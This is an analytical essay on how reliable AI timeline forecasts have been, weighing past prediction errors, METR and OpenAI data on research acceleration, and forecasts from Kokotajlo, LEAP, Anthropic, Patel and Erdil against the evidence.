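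This evidence is important but difficult to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the authors' model implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either something unlikely happened, or METR's estimate is too high, or the model was too confident. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

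I. J. Good pushed his predicted dates back as they approached, but Lifland moved his two years later and then about five years earlier within 20 months. Lifland was responding to new evidence each time, as a forecaster should, but swings that large suggest that any one of his medians should have a wide range around it.

### Naam's objection

Naam's comparison of benchmark trends with real work is also an objection to AI 2027. He used data from Google as well as OpenAI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. (He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.) Benchmark trends implied task lengths of about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. The task lengths in the original AI 2027 scenario were too high by a factor of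 more than 100.

Part of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure a task. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A task of nearly three hours on METR's scale could then take an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes. At the full factor of ten, the gaps of 33 and 41 would shrink to about three and four. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written before Naam's article, put the gap between METR's tasks and random tasks at AI companies at a factor of two or three and suggested it was not growing quickly.

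Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, which is the more serious part of the objection. A constant factor of 33 would put real work about five doublings behind, or 20 months at the recent pace. A widening gap could delay the takeoff for much longer. An earlier post by Todd points to some evidence against a widening gap. When METR rated its tasks by messiness, AI did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. However, none of those tasks was as messy as original research.

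OpenAI's figures are mixed. The first two rows below, from its *Research acceleration* (2026), show the share of tasks that agents completed without help at two task lengths. The last two rows are rough estimates from a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
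| Estimated task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of task that AI could complete with 50% success doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. At 80% success, it grew by less than a third in seven months. The 80% estimates are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data, but the October figure agrees with Naam's. So his claim of slow growth holds at 80%, the success rate he chose, while at 50% AI has improved about as fast on real work as on benchmarks.

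A high success rate is hard to reach in a real workplace because some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Lee notes that real tasks often involve other people and have goals that can change along the way. If one task in ten is impossible as written, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to score 80% overall. The 80% figure still matters to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, because failures take time to find, whatever their cause.

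The company data also have weaknesses. Google published figures for only one period, which can't show growth. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so the average depends on which tasks staff delegate. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the report. If staff now delegate harder work, the figures understate the improvement.

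In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a figure of 16 minutes, because OpenAI described tasks the system can do but didn't report how often it succeeds.

Naam's figures measure how much work AI can do alone, but the takeoff in AI 2027 depends on how much AI speeds up research. The two can differ because even an unreliable agent can save a researcher time. METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people using AI as an assistant, but OpenAI's data show less acceleration. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

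## Which errors recur, and whether they justify a discount

AI progress ran somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, but by November 2026 one of the scenario's most important measures was ahead of schedule. Earlier forecasts had also erred in both directions.

| Forecasts | What people predicted | Method | Forecast horizon | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking machines, 1957–1973 | A chess champion, then machines as intelligent as people | Judgement, from a few early programs | 10 to 50 years | Later than most predicted |
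| Surveys of AI researchers, 2016–2024 | High-level machine intelligence and narrower milestones | Questionnaires | A few years to over a century | Main event pending, but its median date has moved earlier; milestones mixed |
| Uses of computers, 1960s | Shared computers, home shopping, picture telephones | Essays, expert panels, sales plans | 10 to 40 years | Many uses correct, but often in another form |
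| Computing power, 1965–2020 | Better chips, then machines to match the brain | Trend extrapolation | 10 to 50 years | Chips about on time; Moravec's early dates for intelligence too soon, Cotra's now looks too late |
| Driverless cars and radiologists, 2012–2019 | Machines replacing both jobs | Company plans, expert judgement | 1 to 10 years | Later than predicted; the number of radiologists grew |
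| Productivity and AI adoption | Higher output from computers; revenue from AI | Historical analogy, surveys | Often undated for output; 1 to 2 years for revenue | Output rose after a long delay; revenue came sooner than predicted |
| Tournaments and surveys on tests and proofs, 2019–2026 | Benchmark scores and solved problems | Combined forecasts from many people | Under 1 year to about 30 | Mostly sooner, in mathematics by decades |
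| *AI 2027* | Steps towards superintelligence | A dated scenario | Up to 5 years | Slower at first; the speed-up of research later came sooner |

Adding ten years to every date would have improved some of these forecasts and made others much worse. The direction of the error depends mostly on the kind of forecast.

The optimists of the 1960s and 2010s relied on impressive demonstrations and expected general intelligence and driverless taxis much too soon. Most benchmark forecasters since 2021 made the opposite mistake and expected slow gains from systems that were improving exponentially. Claude Shannon described this second error in 1963, in the decade when forecasts of general machine intelligence were boldest. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he said that people tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their predictions are usually far too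 conservative.

Adoption forecasts also erred in both directions. Jobs have lasted longer than some experts predicted, while AI revenue has grown faster than some expected. Companies can pay for AI long before it can do a whole job. The weekly newsletter *AI #45* reports that the economist Robin Hanson lost an early bet that revenue from GPT language models would stay below $1 billion.

This pattern has exceptions. Chess is as tidy as any benchmark, but the world champion lost to a computer 30 years later than Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked experts' predicted dates for a list of AI milestones and found six too early and six too late.

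### The false-alarm argument

Experts have predicted human-level AI less often than many people suggest when they argue for discounting what experts say now. Their argument is that experts have been making this prediction since the 1950s and have always been wrong. But in a collection of 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three made between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One of them prepared computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Investors expected too much of such programs, but few people promised them a machine as intelligent as a person.

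Still, there were real false alarms, and Bayes' rule shows how much they should matter. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that human-level AI is near, meaning less than ten years away. If it is near, 80% of experts will say "within ten years". If it isn't, 30% will say so anyway. The reader then hears one expert, picked at random, say "within ten years". The chance that human-level AI is near becomes

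(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08 / 0.35 = 23%

Past false alarms are a reason to raise the 30%. The table shows what happens to the answer.

| Experts who say "within ten years" when it is not near | Chance that it is near, after one expert says so |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 9% |

A reader who raises the false-alarm rate from 30% to 60% should give the expert's statement much less weight, but it still counts slightly in favor of human-level AI being near. At 80%, the statement is not evidence either way. It would count against human-level AI being near only if experts were more likely to say "within ten years" when such AI is far away than when it is close, and there is no obvious reason why they would be. False alarms can therefore justify ignoring experts, but they don't justify choosing a later date than the reader would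 have chosen without hearing from them.

The 80% is the weakest number in this example. Human-level AI has not arrived, so every prediction of it whose deadline has passed is a false alarm, and we can't tell from the record how many experts would speak up if it were close. Inventors sometimes fail to see their own success coming. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. If 40% of experts, rather than 80%, would recognize that human-level AI was near, the statement would raise the chance from 10% to only 13%.

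How the reader came to hear the expert's prediction also matters. Out of 100 experts, 30 would say "within ten years" even if human-level AI were far off, so a journalist who wants such a quotation can always find one. A single quotation in a newspaper is therefore almost no evidence. Knowing whether 30 or 80 of the 100 agree is much more informative.

Some supposed false alarms were only warnings that something might happen. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a doctor whose patient keeps increasing the dose of an experimental drug. The doctor warns at 100, 250 and 500 milligrams that a higher dose may be unsafe, but each time the patient is fine and trusts the doctor less. The patient then takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would be fatal, so the earlier warnings weren't failed predictions. This defense doesn't apply to Simon and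 Newell, who gave a deadline and no probability.

### When experts copy one another

If several experts reach the same view independently, the evidence adds up quickly. With the original figures of 80% and 30%, two experts who say "within ten years" raise the chance from 10% to 44%, three raise it to 68% and five to 94%. But if four of the five are repeating the first, the reader has heard only one opinion, and the chance should stay at 23%.

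People who discuss AI forecasts copy one another. *Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two online forums named the people whose views on AI timelines they relied on most. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey can't show how common such deference is elsewhere. Some of those who named themselves may have been less independent than they thought. One reader commented that dates they had heard from Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo had strongly influenced their own view, though they would give those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

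*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people say whose forecast they are repeating. This would help readers spot forecasts copied from someone else, but not forecasts that rely on the same evidence. Experts who have never spoken to each other may all shorten their timelines after trying the same new model, and they will all be wrong if that model is less useful than it seems.

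The case against the experts is also weaker if forecasters copied one another. Of the 65 forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. If members of a group shared their reasons, a dozen failed forecasts from that group may amount to only one or two independent mistakes.

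### Are today's forecasts still too slow?

Forecasters underestimated AI on mathematics tests in 2021 and 2022, and on unsolved problems in 2026, so perhaps we should move all the dates in today's forecasts earlier rather than later.

Correcting new forecasts for past errors assumes that forecasters don't learn from their mistakes. Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 forecasts for the MATH benchmark were far too low, but his new forecasts a year later were close to the results. Raising those new forecasts to correct for the first miss would have counted the same evidence twice. But others have learned more slowly. In spring 2026 most forecasters again expected too little progress on METR's time horizon, so a modest upward correction to benchmark forecasts still seems reasonable.

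The same assumption lies behind a common argument for later dates. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* complains that forecasters keep "kicking the can down the road", noting that the date in AI 2027 had slipped to 2029 and that Metaculus' date for AGI had moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year. The complaint would be justified if the dates always moved later, because readers could then improve on any forecast by adding a few years immediately. I. J. Good's dates did move later, but the AI 2027 team moved its dates earlier again in 2026, and the median date in AI Impacts' surveys has moved earlier three times in a row. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the survey revisions are only weak evidence that researchers are adjusting too slowly.

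It is harder to defend applying the correction for benchmark forecasts to forecasts about jobs. A forecaster whose prediction for a mathematics test was 30 points too low has learned something about mathematics tests, but not necessarily about jobs. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew slowly in 2026, even as benchmark scores rose quickly. Musk's forecasts for driverless cars also show that some people who expect fast progress are far too early.

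A more selective version of the argument is to trust only the people who have been right. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, describes attending a conference in 2015 and dismissing its worries about AI as speculation about a technology that did not exist. Matthews now calls that an error and has much more trust in the people who took AI seriously. Some of their later forecasts have done well. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and when Matthews wrote, the total was on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

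A good record is a reason to listen to someone, but Matthews chose these people after seeing the results. Matthews also works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to them. An earlier group of technology optimists that Matthews mentions, the Extropians, made predictions that went badly wrong. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about long-run risk. Matthews argues only for keeping an open mind about predictions such as 30% annual economic growth, while still thinking them unlikely.

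### Choosing a reference class

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo defines reference class forecasting as estimating the probability of an event from how often similar events happened in similar situations. He complains that people now use its popular name, the "outside view", for many other kinds of reasoning, and he recommends dropping the term. His complaint applies to many arguments about AI timelines, because a comparison with one failed prediction is only an analogy, and a reference class needs a list of cases that includes the predictions that succeeded.

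Even with a proper list, the answer depends on which cases belong on it. Of the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought very likely by 2000, about 45% arrived on time, but in computing and communication about 80% did. Someone who thinks of AI as computing will therefore start from a much higher figure than someone who thinks of it as one more ambitious technology. A reference class can also go out of date. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* lists notable mathematical conjectures as one possible class, but the past rate reflects how quickly human mathematicians solved them, and AI solved hundreds of open problems in 2026.

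The unit of measurement matters as much as the reference class. If the class is the years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, it contains 70 years in which nobody built human-level AI. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of at least one success in the next k attempts, after n failures, at k/(n + k + 1). Counting each year as one attempt gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of human-level AI in the next ten years.

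Counting by years treats a year of research in 1960 as equal to a year in 2026, although far more people now work on AI and they have vastly more computing power. Suppose researchers put as much effort into AI over the next ten years as they did in the previous 70. If we count effort instead of years, the next decade contains 70 attempts, and the rule gives 70/141, or about 50%, from the same record of failure.

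Laplace's rule also assumes a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, which is far too high for AI in 1956. If we start from 1% instead, the two answers fall to about 6% and 29%. A reference class can therefore support the 10% in the Bayes example, but it can also support figures several times larger.

### What studies of long-range forecasting can show

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had checked the accuracy of large collections of forecasts of any kind made at least ten years ahead, and found it difficult to learn much from them.

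Vague wording was one reason past technology forecasts were hard to learn from. A 1964 forecast expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and it was close to the actual figure of about 370. Few forecasters had said how confident they were, and few studies included a simple rival forecast for comparison. Even in the most prominent exercises, the organizers had apparently never gone back to check the results. Fye's study concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by its model of random guessing. He commissioned a follow-up from the same researchers and found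 that hard to learn from too.

Muehlhauser's article shows that past long-range forecasting exercises were too badly designed for us to tell whether such forecasting works. Although it is sometimes cited as evidence that long-range forecasting doesn't work, it supports neither a discount nor confidence.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has better data, because he asked experts precise questions and scored their probabilities. In a 2015 book he wrote that experts' accuracy in his early research had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller drop than he had expected. A footnote in the Open Philanthropy version of Muehlhauser's article describes unpublished data from Tetlock's later tournaments, in which superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before.

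Some of Tetlock's early questions had horizons of up to 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and forecasts from 1997 about which countries' borders would change. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

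| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: "nothing changes" | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: "nothing changes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

At 25 years, both groups clearly beat a forecast of no change on both subjects, so long-range forecasting is not always hopeless. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, possibly because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while borders depend on politics.

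The study also provides real figures to compare with the invented 80% and 30%. When nuclear experts gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. False alarms were therefore common, but the counts behind these percentages show that the experts raised the alarm in about 74% of the cases where the event happened and only 2% of those where it did not. A high forecast from an expert was strong evidence, even though nearly a quarter of such forecasts were wrong. The share of alarms that prove false doesn't tell us how much to trust the next one unless we also know how often experts raised no alarm, and the record of early AI forecasts mostly omits this.

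These results are hard to apply to AI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI changes quickly. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries on the nuclear list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, while others, such as Sweden and Brazil, were easy to rule out. Some countries had already built nuclear weapons, but forecasters have no past cases of human-level AI to work from.

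Tetlock and colleagues also calculated how the scores would have changed if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The proliferation experts had given such a war an average chance of 5% within ten years, and the others 13%. Because there was no war, the experts scored better on that question. If there had been one, they would have done worse over the 10- and 25-year forecasts combined, scoring 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. People who give human-level AI a low chance of arriving each year have the same advantage until it arrives.

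## Current AI timelines checked against the record

No single correction would have fixed all the old forecasts, so we need to check current ones one at a time. For each forecast we can ask exactly what event it predicts, whether that event concerns what AI can do or how people use it, what trend or argument supports the date, what its author predicted before, and what evidence by the end of 2027 would count against it. The table covers the first two questions for six forecasts that were still open in early December 2026.

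| Forecaster | Event | Ability or use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Ability | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo's simple model, August 2026 | A leading AI company would sooner lose its engineers than its coding AI | Ability, judged by a choice no company has to make | May 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | Ability | 2030 |
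| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Could be either | 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Ability | 2042 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Ability, plus price and recognition | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

### The AI Futures Project's coding model

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of what it calls the "Automated Coder". Until 2026 it predicted the date mainly from METR's time horizon, which required guessing the horizon an AI would need to replace a company's engineers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut his guess for the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he assumed, this change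 brings the date forward by about six months.

In August 2026 the group added a method it prefers, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In Kokotajlo's simple version, AI now makes them twice as fast, the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and the Automated Coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows the results for other inputs, counting from August 2026.

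| Speed-up now | Doubling time of the excess | Speed-up needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 20 | 53 | January 2031 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 | May 2027 |

Raising the requirement to 32, the median figure in the group's full model, adds only about four months. The current speed-up and its doubling time matter much more, and nobody has measured either well. The 1.2 is the top of the range METR found in its later study of programmers, and the 4 is what Anthropic's staff reported in April. Those staff estimates had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo adjusted this to 3.5 months because the newest model was unusually far ahead of the trend, then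 settled on five, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. His figure of 2 has some independent support. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that Anthropic's individual researchers are probably more than twice as fast as before AI, since the company reports that contributors now merge eight times as much code a day.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on the time horizon, the coding speed-up and company revenue all gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he guessed the inputs for all three, and the group admits that it may have subconsciously leaned towards its existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be.

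The group's record also shows how hard it is to correct a model by instinct. In 2025, Eli Lifland's median was 2030. The group's model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he chose a later date because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date, and he again set his own date later than the model's. Three months later, METR's findings at Anthropic led the group to move its dates earlier again.

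Kokotajlo's inputs imply that programmers will be about 10 times as fast with AI by December 2027. With an eight-month doubling time, they would be 5 times as fast, so a careful measurement showing that they were only 3 times as fast would be strong evidence against his forecast. Staff surveys can't provide that measurement. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive in autumn 2026, while METR estimated that the company's progress had only doubled in speed. People overestimate how much AI helps them, and a programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. A better test would be a randomized trial in which programmers do some of their work without AI.

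The group now forecasts what will happen if companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown could prevent a fair test. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. If companies did so and 2028 passed without an Automated Coder, that would not show the forecast was wrong.

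### What the LEAP panel's 2050 means

The LEAP experts' median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked the experts how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked them to assume that this would happen and to give a date. The median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

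Multiplying these by 80% gives a chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance then reaches 50% in about 2058, not 2050. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

The definition is demanding too. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. If a company built a system this capable in 2040 but it cost ten times as much as human labor, or if most of the panel remained unconvinced, the date would be later than 2040.

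The panel hadn't dated AGI this way before, but it had rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who gave ratings both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. So far, the panel has revised its views in the direction its errors in forecasting benchmarks would suggest, but only slightly.

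By the end of 2027, only the arrival of AGI could refute the experts' median forecast of 2050. Their forecast for METR's time horizon is easier to check. They gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. Even at the slower pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours by about February 2027. If that happens, the experts will again have been years too cautious about a benchmark. That wouldn't show that they were equally wrong about AGI, which depends on much messier work.

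### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei has described such AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The systems would work for days or weeks without supervision, and companies could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt defined the forecast in enough detail to score it. He took powerful AI to mean systems that could do virtually all AI research, most remote scientific work inside a given company, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He considers the forecast false if AI is clearly incapable of all of these at the start of July 2027. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because it required much faster progress than METR's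 trend.

Greenblatt also derived intermediate predictions by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. By September 2026, AI should have completed most engineering tasks that take a person many months, and by December it should have fully automated the engineering side of AI research. Neither seems close. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help only 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, and METR found that Anthropic's speed-up came mostly from AI assisting people.

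But some of Greenblatt's own expectations were also too low. He extended METR's trend to an 80% time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos preview passed that by May. He had expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic. One part of Amodei's description, that AI can prove famous unsolved theorems, has already come true. The forecast as a whole will probably fail, but a 6% chance now looks a little low.

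The more confident Anthropic was in its forecast, the more a miss should count against it. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, though Amodei has at other times said only that powerful AI "could" arrive by then. If he meant 50%, a miss would favor Greenblatt's forecast by 94 to 50, or less than two to one, while a success would favor Anthropic's by 50 to 6, or more than eight to one.

Amodei has since given a wider range. He told Patel in February 2026 that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90% and thought it might come much sooner. That forecast is reasonable, but it wouldn't excuse a miss on the earlier one. Amodei's call for a slowdown wouldn't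 easily excuse a miss either, because Anthropic's share prospectus specifies that the call does not describe the company's own development timelines, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

OpenAI has a narrower goal: to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and a company has reasons to choose an ambitious one, as Ford and GM did when they set dates for driverless cars.

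### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's 2040

Patel has no company to promote, and his predicted date has moved much earlier. In a 2025 interview on the Limitless Podcast he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040. Earlier in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away", and possibly only months, as quoted in Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He also expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026).

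A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. Almost every forecaster had underestimated it, so it was right to update. It is less clear how far the lesson extends. AI research resembles mathematics in that researchers can often check an idea by training a model and measuring its performance. But a computer can check a proof cheaply, while testing a training method at full scale can take months and be very expensive. Other fields have even less in common with mathematics. Patel had long argued that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back, and he pressed Amodei about it in February. Proofs of famous theorems don't show that anyone has solved that problem.

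If no AI can match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027, the most aggressive part of Patel's forecast will be wrong, but his "couple of years" runs to late 2028. If AIs become no more reliable at long, messy research tasks, that would be better evidence against him than another year of benchmark scores.

On 27 November Patel published a debate, "AI researchers debate what we should do next", in which Erdil, an AI researcher, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert. Because his forecast allows for very fast progress, almost nothing short of an intelligence explosion could contradict it by the end of 2027.

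### How much of the spread comes from definitions

We can separate disagreement about words from disagreement about progress by comparing how many years each forecast puts between one event and a much harder one. The LEAP experts put eight-hour software tasks in 2030 and agreement on AGI in 2050, a gap of 20 years. Patel puts AI that matches the best AI researchers in about 2028 and AI that matches the best experts everywhere in 2030, a gap of about two years.

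So how much a definition matters depends on how fast the forecaster thinks AI will improve. If each advance brings the next one sooner, the milestones come close together and the exact wording hardly matters. If progress is steadier, a stricter definition can add decades. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the dates for the Automated Coder and the LEAP panel's AGI. But they can't explain why Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, while the panel doesn't give a lower standard an even chance until the 2050s. Price and recognition might add several years to the panel's date, but hardly 20.

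Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. Suppose two people agree that AI has an 80% chance of matching experts in every field by 2030 if it does, and a 10% chance if it does not. One thinks a great speed-up is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely. The first should then put the overall chance of AI matching experts by 2030 at 66%, and the second should put it at 24%. The first person's median date is therefore before 2030, while the second's may be in the 2040s.

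The history of computing is little help in choosing between them. Engineers have used computers to design chips for half a century, so each generation of chips helped produce the next, yet the number of transistors kept doubling about every two years. That counts somewhat against an explosion. But the design software only did parts of the job, and people still came up with the ideas. No past machine could do most of the research needed to improve itself, as the machine I. J. Good had in mind would.

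People who expect AI to take longer sometimes argue that every exponential curve eventually flattens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases where forecasters predicted flattening too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept expecting solar power growth to stall. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted flattening curves to METR's time horizons, and the next model's time horizon was far above them. These are selected failures, and the article also includes one curve that did flatten, the airspeed record, at about 3,500 km/h. A forecaster who expects a trend to flatten needs a reason for it to flatten at a particular point, such as the physical limits of aircraft engines.

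### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. Its researchers were not confident about this, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more data.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models, trained to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first jump, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. It found acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved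 two to three times as fast as others. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025, but thinks AI assistance has played a larger part since.

Newer evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predict a set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so lower scores are better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%.

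Working for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The commenter gw objects in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of delayed improvements at once. If so, the sharp bend exaggerates the change. The fall from 0.99 in late 2022 to roughly 0.76 for a model that OpenAI used for mathematics in 2026 averages about 0.06 a year, less than half the recent rate. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only part of it to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The philosopher Toby Ord has also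 suggested that the curve's shape might be an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the set of test code is small.

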